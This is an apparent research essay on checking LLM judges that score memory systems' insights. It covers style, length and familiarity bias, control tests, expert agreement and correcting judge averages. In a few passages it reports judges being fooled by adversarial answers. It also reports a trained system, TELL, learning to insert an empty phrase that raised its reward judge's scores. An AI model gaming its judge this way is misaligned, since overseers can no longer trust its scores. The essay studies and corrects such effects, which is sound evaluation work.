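A limit on the total score would prevent a false but specific insight from earning a high average. For example, an insight with a grounding score of 1 or 2 could receive no more than 2 overall. Roy and colleagues use limits like this, among other changes, to repair rubrics. Their revisions reduced the success rate of attempts to fool the judge from 46.4% to 36.0%, while agreement between judges barely changed.

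*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) recommends that researchers who check the judge against human labels report how often it wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects an answer on each criterion. A single reliability figure for the whole rubric doesn't show these error rates, and it depends partly on which answers are in the sample.

Completeness needs a separate measure. Researchers could collect the sound insights from every system, from the annotations and from experts' own reading of the conversation, merge those that make the same claim, and calculate the share that each system found. If there were 12 distinct insights about a character, a system that found two of them would cover 17%.

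## Separating wording from content in the judge's scores

The fifth premise of the blind test is that the judge doesn't prefer the annotation style. Even without seeing the reference annotations, GPT-5.1 may give higher scores to any system that has learned to write like DeepSeek-V3.2, which wrote them, because it prefers that style.

This risk is greatest when a language model wrote the annotations. Different models train on much of the same text, so one model may rate phrasing that another often produces as good writing. A human annotator's habits might just as easily lower a system's score.

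### How wording can inflate a lead

Suppose a judge rates four versions of an insight. The content is either strong or weak, and the wording is either plain or in the annotation style. The scores are invented.

| | Annotation style | Plain wording |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strong content | 4.6 | 4.3 |
| Weak content | 4.4 | 4.1 |

Strong content adds 0.2 points to the judge's score and the annotation style adds 0.3, each independently of the other. A trained system that writes strong insights in the annotation style would average 4.6, while a baseline with weak insights in plain wording would average 4.1. The trained system's insights are better, but 0.3 points of its 0.5-point lead come from wording. A system with weak content in the annotation style would score 4.4, higher than the 4.3 for a system with strong content in plain wording.

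A blind test normally produces only two of these four scores, the 4.6 and the 4.1. Those two could result from any mixture of content and wording. To get the other two, researchers must rewrite the trained system's insights in plain wording and the baseline's insights in the annotation style.

The two effects may not simply add up. If weak content in the annotation style scored 4.2 instead of 4.4, strong content would be worth 0.4 points in the annotation style but only 0.2 in plain wording. One solution is to average the two. Let $S$ be a score, with the first subscript for strong or weak content and the second for annotation style or plain wording. Then

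$$\text{content} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(S_{sa}-S_{wa}) + (S_{sp}-S_{wp})\big], \qquad \text{wording} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(S_{sa}-S_{sp}) + (S_{wa}-S_{wp})\big].$$

In the changed example, content accounts for 0.3 points and wording for 0.2, which again add up to the lead of 0.5.

### Evidence that judges reward wording

The clearest recent evidence concerns confident wording. In *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5 write a confident and a cautious version of each of 504 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, an AI conference, instructing it to keep the claims and evidence the same. Six models then reviewed the versions one at a time and rated them from 1 to 10.

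All six models scored the confident version higher between 1.3 and 7.0 times as often as the cautious one. The effect was strongest for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which scored the confident version higher for 40% of papers and the cautious version higher for 6%, with ties for the rest. For 21% of papers, only the confident version passed the acceptance threshold.

Most of this effect seems to be a penalty for hedging. The cautious versions had 13.6 hedges, such as "may", per 1,000 words, compared with 1.5 in the original papers and 0.8 in the confident versions. All six models scored the cautious versions below the originals, but only two scored the confident versions significantly above them.

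The hedges may also have changed the meaning slightly. The cautious versions scored 0.895 on an automatic measure of factual consistency with the original, and the confident ones scored 0.965. A change in meaning matters more for insights, because the degree of certainty is part of the claim. When the evidence fits two motives, as it does for the woman with tuberculosis, a judge that penalises hedging would give the less accurate insight a higher score.

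The effect might still be too small to explain DualMem's results. GPT-5.5, the model in the study most similar to GPT-5.1, scored the confident versions only about 0.1 points higher on average. That would be about 0.04 points on a 1-to-5 scale, where DualMem-RL leads PreMem\* by 0.33. But the largest average difference, 0.8 points for GLM4.7, would be about 0.36 on the same scale. The effect might also be larger for one-sentence insights, because a single "may" is a much larger part of a sentence than of a whole paper.

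Findings conflict on whether LLM judges favor longer answers. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) gave five judges 50 pairs of answers in which one answer was about 2.8 times as long but no better. The share of pairs in which a judge chose the longer answer, minus the share in which it chose the shorter one, ranged from +0.44 for Llama 3.3 70B to −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4, though the latter is a net difference of only six pairs. In another 25 pairs, the shorter answer was a cut-off version of the longer one, and each judge preferred the complete answer at least 88% of the time.

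By contrast, *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found a length bias below 0.011 for all 21 judges it tested, but it used only one prompt and one way of varying length. The direction of the bias can also differ between models. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested reward models, which score answers during training, on correct and incorrect solutions to maths problems. One model chose the correct solution 84% of the time when the correct solution was wordy and 50% when it was concise. For another model, the figures were 56% and 81%. A team therefore needs to measure length bias with its own judge and rubric.

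Soumik found a stronger preference for formatting. Four of the five judges preferred an answer with headings and lists to the same content in plain prose in 73% to 97% of pairs, compared with an average of 57% for two human annotators. Formatting matters less for one-sentence insights, and a blind test should put every insight in the same format anyway, which removes the difference.

### Familiar phrasing

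Perplexity measures how predictable a text is to a particular model. If the model gives word $w_i$ a probability $p(w_i)$ based on the words before it, the perplexity of a text of $N$ words is

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(w_i)\Big).$$

A text in which every word has a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and more predictable text has a lower perplexity.

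*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) found that most judges gave higher ratings to text with lower perplexity, whether or not they had written it. This suggests that judges favour their own output because it is familiar. It would also explain how GPT-5.1 could favour DeepSeek-V3.2's phrasing without any tie to that model.

However, predictable text may also be better text. *Evaluating the Evaluator* (Murugadoss, Poelitz et al., 2024) compared perplexity with human ratings on eight datasets. For text-quality criteria such as fluency, perplexity had a correlation of 0.51 with the human ratings, compared with 0.44 for the scores that models gave when prompted. A judge whose scores follow perplexity may therefore be agreeing with people, at least on how well a text reads.

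*Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) later found that familiarity is only part of the explanation. When judges compared answers in different languages, their preferences correlated with the difference in perplexity at about −0.3 to −0.4, which accounts for 9% to 16% of the variation. Judges still favoured English answers over Chinese ones when the perplexity difference was the same. Matching insights for perplexity would therefore not remove every stylistic preference.

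### Rewriting the insights and damaging their content

A researcher can test for a preference by changing the wording and the content separately. The table lists four controls and the results to expect from a judge that responds to content.

| Control | Expected result | Warning sign |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rewrite every system's insights in another style | Scores and the gap between systems stay about the same | The gap shrinks |
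| Keep the style but damage the content | The score for the damaged quality falls sharply | Scores barely change |
| Pair an insight with the wrong character or conversation | Plausibility or grounding falls sharply | Scores stay high |
| Adjust for length | The gap stays about the same | The gap shrinks |

Zhang and colleagues report none of these controls for the blind test.

In *Style Wins, Substance Loses*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) combined the first two. They had DeepSeek-V3 write 15 versions of each of 600 research ideas from conference papers. Some versions changed only the style, for instance by making the claims overconfident or adding a grand vision. Others kept the persuasive wording but removed the substance or introduced a logical flaw, and one added real substance.

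Their style bias index subtracts the effect of a neutral paraphrase, because any rewrite can change a score a little. The plain version that they use as a baseline cancels out of the formula, which leaves

$$\text{SBI} = \text{average of } \big|J(\text{restyled}) - J(\text{paraphrased})\big|,$$

where *J* is the judge's score. They also measured how often a judge scored the version with better content higher, both in general and when the weaker version had the more persuasive wording.

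Across four general-purpose judges, restyling changed scores by 0.57 points on average. The judges scored the better version higher in 50% of pairs, or 55% when the weaker version was more persuasive. A tie counts as a failure, so these percentages aren't equivalent to guessing. Without background literature, Qwen3.5-4B recognised the better version in 86% of pairs and Llama 3.1 8B in 2%.

A judge can also appear unbiased because it hardly distinguishes between ideas. OpenReviewer, a model trained to review papers, had a style bias of only 0.08 when it received background literature, but it never scored the better version higher. A stable score after rewriting is therefore good evidence only if the same judge lowers its score when the content gets worse.

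The style bias index has two weaknesses for comparing systems. First, it averages absolute differences, so random variation in the scores raises it even if the judge has no preference, and it doesn't show which style the judge prefers. Second, it includes clarity, the criterion that restyling affected most, and restyling can make an idea easier or harder to understand. For RoleMemo, the more useful measure would be how much DualMem-RL's lead over PreMem\* changes after rewriting, provided the rewrites keep the content.

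People need to check that a rewrite keeps the original claims, because even a careful rewriter changes some of them. Two annotators found that about 93% of the style-only rewrites Ji and colleagues sampled preserved the scientific substance, but only 87.5% of the most hyped ones did. In RoleMemo's reference insight about the woman with tuberculosis, the words "not physical discomfort" are part of the style but also make a claim. A plain version would have to keep that claim: "She avoids people because she fears stigma. Physical discomfort isn't the reason."

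A rewrite that doesn't change a judge's preference may have been too subtle. Macharla Vasu and colleagues faced this problem with a second set of rewrites, which imitated native and non-native English and had no significant effect on any of the six judges. They then told three judges to give substantial weight to linguistic style. These judges preferred the native version 2.2 to 6.8 times as often as the non-native one, so the rewrites differed enough to affect a biased judge.

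For the damage control, the damaged insight should keep the length and sentence pattern of the original. "Her social withdrawal stems from anger at the conductor, not physical discomfort" sounds like the reference insight, but nothing in the excerpts supports it. A judge that responds to content should lower the grounding score by several points. Swapping the two causes in the reference would be a poor test, because physical discomfort after a long illness may fit the evidence nearly as well as stigma. People should confirm that each damaged insight is worse than the original.

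Telling the judge to ignore style is unlikely to be enough to remove style bias. When Ji and colleagues prompted the four judges to consider the influence of style before scoring, the average style bias was 0.58, against 0.57 without the prompt. The judges recognised the better version slightly more often with the prompt, in 55% of pairs.

### Pairing an insight with the wrong evidence

The mismatch control leaves the insight unchanged, so no rewriter can introduce errors. The section on the rubric described moving an insight to a different character to test whether it is too generic. Changing the profile and the conversation separately also shows which material the judge uses. Replacing only the profile with another character's should lower persona plausibility. Replacing only the conversation should lower grounding and change plausibility much less.

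A judge that ignores the evidence can still seem accurate in an ordinary test. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) studied models that compare answers about images and tend to choose the more informative one. The models were more than 65% accurate when the more informative answer was wrong in 32% of cases. When the researchers raised that share to 50%, accuracy fell to just above chance. Similarly, a judge that rewards confident, specific-sounding insights will do well as long as most of them are correct.

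A good judge's scores can stay high after a mismatch, because some tasks don't depend on the extra material. Krumdick and colleagues gave judges a reference answer to a different question. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, the judges' agreement with experts averaged 0.50 on Cohen's kappa, close to the 0.46 without any reference. The judges could apparently rely on their own knowledge of finance and mathematics. General knowledge can't explain why a particular woman stopped going to choir, so giving a judge the wrong conversation should lower its score for any specific insight about her.

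### Adjusting for length

Researchers can also adjust for length without changing any text. They fit a regression to the scores of all the insights, such as

$$\text{score} = \alpha_c + \beta\,[\text{new system}] + \gamma\,\log(\text{length}) + \epsilon.$$

The term $\alpha_c$ accounts for some characters being easier than others, $\gamma$ is the effect of length, and $\epsilon$ is the remaining error. The coefficient $\beta$ estimates the gap between the new system and the baseline for insights of equal length.

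*Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) describes a well-known version of this method, the length-controlled win rate, which removes the effect of length. Using it brought an automatic ranking of chatbots closer to one based on human votes.

The same paper cites the argument that longer answers win mainly because they contain more information, so the effect of length should not be removed entirely. An insight that connects two facts usually needs more words than one that explains a single fact. Adjusting for length would then remove part of a real advantage. The adjusted result is also unreliable if one system's insights are nearly all longer than the other's, because the regression has few insights of similar length to compare.

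Soumik's two kinds of pairs help with the first problem. If a judge gives extra points for padding, the adjustment is justified. If it gives extra points only when the longer version is more complete, the unadjusted gap is the better estimate. Reporting the gap with and without the adjustment lets readers see how much the adjustment changes it.

### The reference annotations as a comparison point

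The judge rates the reference annotations as it rates any other set of insights, so a system can score higher than they do. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless treat the references' average of 4.67 as an upper bound, and conclude from DualMem-RL's 4.62 that its insights are nearly as good.

*Show, Don't TELL* (Creo and Ranganath, 2026) describes TELL, a system that decides whether a person or an AI wrote a text and explains the evidence. For each of 200 texts, five LLM judges ranked TELL's explanation and five human experts' comments by how convincing they were, without knowing who had written which. TELL won 72.3% of its comparisons with the experts. If the experts' comments had been an upper bound, TELL could not have won more than half.

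This doesn't prove that TELL's explanations were better. They averaged 444 characters, compared with 357 for the experts' comments, and Creo and Ranganath report no adjustment for length. The judges also didn't know who had really written each text, so a persuasive argument for the wrong answer could win.

Creo and Ranganath controlled for style by having a model rewrite the experts' comments to resemble TELL's, but this can also change the content. In their own example, an expert had noted that the text didn't call its professors doctors, and the rewriter changed "professors" to "instructors". The judge ranked this comment last, partly because it made claims about "instructors/doctors" that were not in the passage. The rewriter may therefore have caused some of the weakness the judge found.

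Training may also have taught TELL to use wording that judges score highly. During training, it began adding that a feature was "a very common strong AI sign", an empty phrase that raised its scores from the reward judge. Creo and Ranganath changed that judge's prompt to stop this, and they used five other judges in the final comparison. Some of those five could still have given higher scores to confident wording, as the reward judge did.

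For RoleMemo, Zhang and colleagues argue that the references' score of 4.67, below the maximum of 5, is consistent with a judge that applies the rubric strictly "rather than rewarding provenance". But GPT-5.1 was not told where any insight came from, so it had no source label to reward. A judge that liked the annotation style could also have given the references 4.67. If that style added 0.3 points, as in the invented example, it would raise the scores of the references and DualMem-RL equally, leaving the small gap between them unchanged but making DualMem-RL's lead over PreMem\* too large.

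The references would be more useful alongside a low comparison point, such as the same annotations paired with the wrong conversations. If these mismatched references averaged 1.5, PreMem\*, at 4.29, would be 88% of the way from them to the correctly paired references, and DualMem-RL would be 98% of the way. If they averaged 4.1, the figures would be 33% and 91%. DualMem-RL would then look much better than PreMem\*, but a judge that gives 4.1 to insights about the wrong conversation would be making little use of the evidence. Scoring plainly worded versions of the references as well would show how much of their 4.67 depends on style.

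### Uncertainty when insights share a character

RoleMemo's evaluation set has about 16 queries for each of its 138 characters, and scores for insights about the same character are unlikely to be independent. If $m$ is the number of insights per character and $\rho$ is the correlation between their scores, the margin of error grows by a factor of

$$\sqrt{1+(m-1)\rho}.$$

If all the scores were independent, the margin for the difference between two systems would be about 0.04 points, as estimated in an earlier section. That margin would be about 1.6 times as large with a correlation of 0.1, and 2.3 times as large with a correlation of 0.3.

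Comparing the systems on the same characters reduces uncertainty, because a difficult character tends to lower both systems' scores. For each character, a researcher subtracts one system's average score from the other's. If these differences have a standard deviation of $s_d$ across $C$ characters, the 95% margin of error for their average is about $1.96\,s_d/\sqrt{C}$. With a standard deviation of 0.3 and 138 characters, the margin would be 0.05, as large as DualMem-RL's lead over DualMem-SFT.

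Resampling gives a similar interval without a formula:

1. Draw 138 characters at random from the 138 in the set, allowing repeats.
2. Keep all the insights about each drawn character, from every system and in every rewritten version.
3. Calculate the gap between the systems, and repeat the process about 10,000 times.
4. Take the range that contains the middle 95% of the gaps.

To test whether rewriting shrinks the gap, the researcher should use the same draw to calculate the gap before and after rewriting, then record the difference. Pombal and colleagues use the same draws for both sides of a comparison for this reason.

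Creo and Ranganath resampled whole documents and got an interval from 68.3% to 76.2% around TELL's win rate of 72.3%, a margin of about 4 percentage points. If they had treated their 5,000 comparisons (five judges × five experts × 200 documents) as independent, the margin would have been about 1.2 points.

Pombal and colleagues, by contrast, resampled individual verdicts. Their programming benchmark had 5,685 tests from 177 problems, about 32 per problem. One bug can make a program fail many tests, and a judge that misses the bug may make the same mistake on all of them. Their interval for GPT-5's self-preference ratio of 20 (16.6 to 24.6) is therefore probably too narrow.

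Resampling characters also can't show how the results depend on the annotator, because one model wrote all of RoleMemo's annotations. Finding that out would require training a version of DualMem on other annotators' material.

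## Comparing the judge with experts and with results in use

Rewriting and damaging insights can show whether a judge responds to content, but not whether the judge values the same content as people who know the subject, or whether highly rated insights are useful. Zhang and colleagues compared GPT-5.1 with people only on the character's replies, so the evidence about judges of insight has to come from other tasks.

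### Where judges and experts disagree

In the closest task, by Han and colleagues, five models each wrote one-sentence descriptions of what interview speakers were trying to express. Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged all 3,560 sentences on standard criteria from Amazon's evaluation service. Trained evaluators rated 60 of the sentences, 12 from each model, with three people rating each one. The table gives average scores on a 1-to-5 scale, with ranks in brackets.

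| Model | Human evaluators | LLM judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.1 | 4.05 (1) | 4.82 (3) |
| Qwen 3 32B | 3.94 (2) | 4.94 (1) |
| Llama 4 Scout | 3.78 (3) | 4.92 (2) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.58 (4) | 4.14 (5) |
| Command R+ | 3.48 (5) | 4.54 (4) |

The judge and the evaluators ranked the same two models at the bottom, so Han and colleagues recommend LLM judges for screening out weak models. The evidence for this is thin, because the rank correlation of 0.60 is not significant with only five models (p = 0.28), and two random rankings would share their bottom two models one time in ten. In addition, Gemini's sentences often broke off halfway, which a judge can detect without understanding the interview.

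The judge did worse on individual sentences that went beyond the speaker's literal words. When an interviewer said "Right, right, oh my god, that's a lot", one model wrote that the interviewer was astonished. People gave this sentence an average of 4.89, but the judge gave it 2 for faithfulness because the speaker hadn't explicitly said so. Another speaker said "Mmm, for math teacher. Yeah, okay", and a model wrote that the speaker was describing extensive experience as an educator. The judge gave that sentence 5, and people gave it 2.22.

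Han and colleagues picked these examples because the disagreement was unusually large. Amazon's definition of faithfulness, staying within the given context, is also narrower than the human evaluators' criteria. But a judge that applied evidential grounding this literally would reject most real insights. For example, the evidence about the woman with tuberculosis doesn't mention stigma.

Judges and experts also disagreed about which research questions were less obvious. Sinhahajari and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Pro score questions from 0 to 3. When the judges scored each question separately, GPT-5.5's best question out of five averaged 2.79 for originality, compared with 2.03 for the question from a published paper. Taking the best of five explains part of this lead. When the judges saw all the candidates together, both scored a GPT-5.5 question as less obvious than the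 paper's in 49% of cases, up from 27% with separate scoring.

Two experts then compared 50 pairs without knowing which question came from a model. The table shows which question each rater considered less obvious.

| Rater | GPT-5.5's question | The paper's question | Tie |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expert 1 | 14% | 78% | 8% |
| Expert 2 | 38% | 56% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82% | 8% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 52% | 18% | 30% |

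The experts found many of the generated questions narrow and too close to the background papers. Sinhahajari and colleagues therefore had the judges score how closely each question was tied to a single background paper. On this criterion, the judges favoured the published papers' questions in 82% and 90% of pairs, so they could detect the weakness even though their novelty scores hadn't reflected it.

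Adding a criterion for narrowness may still not be enough to reproduce the experts' choices. The two judges' choices on narrowness matched the first expert's choices on obviousness in 72% and 76% of pairs. Because all three usually chose the paper's question, they would have matched in about 65% and 71% of pairs by chance. The judges matched the second expert in 46% and 50% of pairs, which is no better than chance.

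The experts' preference isn't conclusive either. Gemini reconstructed the papers' questions with hindsight, from finished, frequently cited work. An expert in the field might also have recognised some of the questions.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could identify which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers preferred. The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose correctly in 60% of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for experienced researchers. The margin of error is about 10 percentage points, so 60% is barely distinguishable from guessing.

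To make the human preferences more consistent, Baig and colleagues had researchers discuss their disagreements before revising their scores, and kept only preferences held with strong confidence. This removes some careless ratings but also close calls, so the 77% probably overstates how often researchers would agree about proposals in general. One reader of the forum post about *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor Fable 5 had enough time or resources to form a considered opinion. The reader estimated that researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and that Fable 5 used few tokens and had no web search.

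A judge can also be too lenient. *TraceDance* (Min, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collected moments when a real agent had made a mistake, such as retrying a failed job without reading its error log, and asked other models what they would do next. Three LLM judges scored each response from 0 to 5 with a rubric and no reference answer. On the 84 responses that people also rated, the judges averaged 2.46 and the people 1.68. People gave a 0 in 39% of their ratings, while the judges' combined score was in the lowest category for only 12% of responses.

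If a judge were equally lenient towards every system, their order wouldn't change. But a judge that rarely gives low scores gives too little weight to serious mistakes, which favours systems that make more of them. This may have happened on RoleMemo, where every system averaged above 4.2 out of 5.

### How much experts agree with one another

Experts often disagree with one another, so a judge that disagrees with them isn't necessarily wrong. The measures in the table aren't directly comparable, but none shows strong agreement between individual raters.

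| Study | What people rated | Agreement between people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Han and colleagues | Interpretations of interview excerpts | Intraclass correlation of 0.49 to 0.55 for one person's rating |
| Sinhahajari and colleagues | Research questions | Same choice in 60% of pairs, where chance would give about 50% |
| Min and colleagues | Agents' next actions | Cohen's kappa of 0.31 |
| Manglik and colleagues | Insights about an agent's failures | Krippendorff's alpha of 0.10 |

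In the study by Min and colleagues, the judges' pass-or-fail decisions agreed with those of two human raters slightly more (kappa of 0.40) than the raters agreed with each other (0.31). A single expert's rating is therefore a weak standard for testing a judge.

Averaging several experts' ratings gives a more reliable standard. For Han and colleagues, the average of three ratings had a reliability of 0.74 to 0.78. Manglik and colleagues needed 12 experts to reach 0.60. If the reliability of one rating is $r$, the reliability of an average of $k$ ratings is

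$$r_k = \frac{kr}{1+(k-1)r}.$$

A value of 0.60 for 12 experts implies about 0.11 for one expert, and reaching 0.80 would take about 32 experts. The insights averaged about 4.2 out of 5, and if most of them were similarly good, small differences in standards would have produced low agreement even among careful experts.

### When people use the insights

Manglik and colleagues compared expert ratings with what happened when engineers used the insights. The experts rated 23 insights about an agent that edits spreadsheets on correctness, depth, evidence and actionability. Eleven of the insights came from Insights Generator, the researchers' own system, and 12 came from a simpler system built on the coding tool Claude Code. Insights Generator averaged 4.25 and the simpler system 4.22. Insights Generator was slightly ahead on depth and the simpler system on correctness, but no difference was significant.

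In a separate experiment, 12 engineers had up to 90 minutes to improve the agent. Six used the Insights Generator report and six used the other system's report, without knowing which system had written theirs. The original agent completed 27.0% of the test tasks. Agents improved with the Insights Generator report completed 57.4%, compared with 43.2% for the other report, a difference of 14.2 points (95% confidence interval 3.6 to 24.8).

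The difference can be this large despite nearly equal ratings because one insight can matter far more than the rest. In a related test on the same benchmark, Insights Generator found that the agent was writing spreadsheet formulas as plain text, so the spreadsheet never calculated them. This accounted for 84% of the failures at that stage. An engineer who learned only this could fix most of those failures, but on a five-point scale the insight can score only slightly higher than one about a rare fault.

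However, all six engineers in a group received the same report, so the result may reflect one unusually good report instead of a better system. Manglik and colleagues also give conflicting information about which model ran the agent, which makes the gains over the original agent less certain than the difference between the groups. When they repeated the experiment on a harder benchmark with eight engineers per group, the results were 20.5% and 18.4%, a smaller difference that was not quite significant (p = 0.053). The original agent scored 19.4%.

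LLM judges did predict which report would be more useful. Judges based on Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 compared whole reports, and both ranked Insights Generator first on the two benchmarks that the engineers worked on. Comparing whole reports may have helped, because the judges could assess how the findings worked together.

The judges were less reliable in two other tests. In the first, another LLM check identified 7 of 35 findings as unsupported, and Manglik and colleagues removed them. The judges still preferred the unfiltered reports in 13 of 16 comparisons, which suggests that they rewarded the number of findings even when some had no support.

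In the second test, Manglik and colleagues removed one component of Insights Generator at a time. Without the tool that extracts information from each trace, the reports received the highest rubric scores from both judges, 1.68 and 1.76 out of 3, compared with 1.50 and 1.49 for the full system. But when a coding agent used this reduced version's reports to improve another agent, that agent completed only 19 of 144 tasks, compared with 34 when the reports came from the full system and about 31 with no changes. The rubric had no penalty for references to traces that didn't exist, which affected 18% of the reduced version's findings. The comparison isn't exact, because the scored reports came from runs with no spending limit and the reports given to the coding agent came from runs with a $50 limit. When the judges compared whole reports directly, both preferred the full system's.

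A study of research ideas shows that expert ratings can also fail to predict results. In earlier work by Si, Yang and Hashimoto, more than 100 researchers wrote or reviewed ideas, and the reviewers rated an LLM's ideas as more novel than those of human experts. For *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), the same team recruited 43 researchers to carry out randomly assigned ideas from both sources. Each spent more than 100 hours on a project and wrote a short paper, which other experts reviewed without knowing whether the idea came from the LLM or a human.

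After the projects were complete, ratings of the LLM's ideas fell significantly more than ratings of the human ideas for novelty, excitement, expected effectiveness and overall quality. The LLM's lead disappeared, and the human ideas scored higher on many measures. The first reviewers had to guess whether an idea would work, while the later ones could see the experiments. The later ratings are therefore better evidence, though they were still expert opinions and depended on how well each researcher had carried out the idea.

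Results in use also depend on the user. A capable user may find the main fault without help, in which case even an excellent insight produces no measurable gain. In one trial by Manglik and colleagues, the spreadsheet agent succeeded on 80% of tasks after a coding agent improved it, whether or not the coding agent had reports from Insights Generator. In a second trial, the spreadsheet agent reached 76% without reports and 88% with them.

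Many insights have no result as clear as a completed task. For a counsellor's memory system, a team could check whether an insight led to a question that the client found relevant, or whether the client later confirmed the motive it suggested. On RoleMemo, whose characters are fictional, the ratings of replies come closest to a result in use, but they only measure whether a reply seems good.

### Testing a judge against several people

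A team that can't measure results in use can still check its judge on a small sample of human ratings. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose asking whether the judge represents a group of people about as well as one of its members does. The test needs at least three people and usually 50 to 100 items:

1. Leave out one person. For each item, compare the judge's rating and that person's rating with the ratings from everyone else.
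2. Calculate how often the judge is at least as close to the others as the left-out person is, and how often the reverse is true. Ties count for both.
3. Test whether the judge's share is significantly higher than the person's share minus an allowance, *ε*. The allowance reflects the lower cost of the judge. Calderon and colleagues use 0.2 when the people are experts and 0.1 when they are crowd workers.
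4. Repeat this for each person, with a statistical correction for running several tests. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of the people.

Suppose three counsellors rate an insight 3, 4 and 5, and the judge rates it 4. With the first counsellor left out, the remaining ratings are 4 and 5. The judge's 4 is closer to them than the first counsellor's 3, so the judge does better than that counsellor on this item.

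Suppose that over 100 insights the judge is at least as close in 65 cases and the counsellor in 60, with 25 ties counted for both. This difference is too small to be significant (t = 0.58), but with an allowance of 0.2 the judge clearly beats this counsellor (t = 2.9). Passing therefore means that the judge is an acceptable substitute given its cost, though it could be somewhat less accurate than the people it replaces.

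Calderon and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets. On nine of them, at least one model passed with some form of prompt, but the results varied within a single task. When the models rated images of skin lesions, they passed the test for colour but did poorly on asymmetry and irregular borders. A team should therefore run the test separately for plausibility, grounding and specificity.

Showing the judge examples of human ratings can help. On a set of summaries, adding four rated examples to GPT-4o mini's prompt raised the average share of people it beat from 0% to 77%. In a blind test of insights, these examples should come from characters outside the test and should not be reference annotations.

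If the people disagree strongly, a judge is unlikely to pass because it has no stable group opinion to match. Manglik and colleagues' experts agreed so little that failing the test against them would be little evidence about the judge's quality. The test also treats the group as correct. For ratings, the ideal judge always gives the group's average, so the test penalizes a judge for noticing a mistake everyone else missed.

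A judge that passes the test could still favour one system. Running the test separately on each system's insights could reveal this if each sample is large enough.

### Correcting the judge's average

Researchers can also use a human-rated sample to correct the judge's scores. For pass-or-fail decisions, the correction uses the formula from Lee and colleagues given earlier, which requires the judge's two error rates.

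The results from Min and colleagues provide an example. Their judges passed 60.7% of the responses that a person passed and, by calculation from their other figures, failed 85% of those that a person failed. On the full benchmark, the judges passed 33.5% of the best model's responses and 22.9% of the worst model's. The corrected rates are

$$\frac{0.335 + 0.85 - 1}{0.85 + 0.607 - 1} \approx 40\%, \qquad \frac{0.229 + 0.85 - 1}{0.85 + 0.607 - 1} \approx 17\%.$$

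The correction more than doubles the gap, from about 11 points to 23, because frequent judging errors hide much of the difference between models. But the result depends heavily on uncertain error rates. The estimate that the judges passed 60.7% of good responses comes from only 28 responses that humans passed. If the true rate were 75%, the corrected gap would be 18 points. The calculation also assumes that the judges have the same error rates for every model.

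The correction also attributes all disagreement between the judges and the people to the judges, although some of it comes from the people. Min and colleagues found that each of the two people passed only 43% of the responses that the other passed. Treating these uncertain human decisions as the truth makes the judges look less accurate than they are and exaggerates the corrected gap.

For average scores, such as those on RoleMemo, the correction is simpler. The team takes the judge's average over all *N* insights and adds the average difference between people and the judge on a random sample of *n* insights:

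$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} J_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \in \text{sample}} (H_i - J_i),$$

where $J_i$ is the judge's score and $H_i$ is the human score. The first row of the table gives the real averages from the blind test. The next two rows are invented.

| | DualMem-RL | PreMem\* |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Judge's average, all insights | 4.62 | 4.29 |
| Judge's average, 100 sampled insights (invented) | 4.60 | 4.30 |
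| People's average, same 100 insights (invented) | 4.10 | 4.05 |
| Correction | −0.50 | −0.25 |
| Corrected average | 4.12 | 4.04 |

In this example, the judge rates both systems too high, especially DualMem-RL, and the correction reduces DualMem-RL's lead from 0.33 points to 0.08. If the differences between human and judge ratings have a standard deviation of 0.8, the margin of error for the corrected lead is about 0.22 points, so DualMem-RL might not be better. Reducing that margin to 0.10 would take about 490 human-rated insights per system. The sample must be random, because choosing difficult cases would overstate the judge's error on the full set.

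Using the judge's scores this way isn't always better than averaging the human ratings alone. If human and judge scores vary by the same amount, the correction is more precise only when their correlation is above 0.5. At a correlation of 0.8 and with many judged insights, the correction is as precise as averaging 2.5 times as many human ratings.

### Using a judge to screen out weak systems

The main argument for LLM judges is that people can't rate everything. In Manglik and colleagues' study, each expert needed about two hours to rate 23 insights. At five minutes per insight, one person would need about 720 hours to rate one insight per RoleMemo query from each of the four systems in the blind test. An LLM judge can do this cheaply and repeat it whenever the rubric changes. It also applies the same prompt to every insight, and its ratings aren't affected by fatigue.

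Judges are often good enough to find systems that are clearly worse. In a study by Manglik and colleagues, four simple baselines that relied mainly on statistics lost all 48 of their comparisons with Insights Generator. The study's two judges, from different companies, ranked the systems similarly, with correlations of 0.99, 0.95 and 0.77 on three benchmarks. A team with ten candidate systems could use a judge to discard the weakest few and save its experts' time for the others, which is the role Han and colleagues recommend.

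Screening fails when the judge is wrong about what makes a good insight. The judges used by Sinhahajari and colleagues would have discarded many of the research questions that experts preferred. A judge that reads too literally could discard the memory system that draws the best inferences. Before relying on a judge for screening, a team should have people rate some insights from every system, including the ones the judge ranks lowest.

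The gap also needs to be larger than the judge's likely bias. In the invented example above, the judge favoured DualMem-RL by 0.25 points, so a lead of 0.33 would be too small to justify discarding PreMem\*. A system that trailed by a full point would be much safer to discard.
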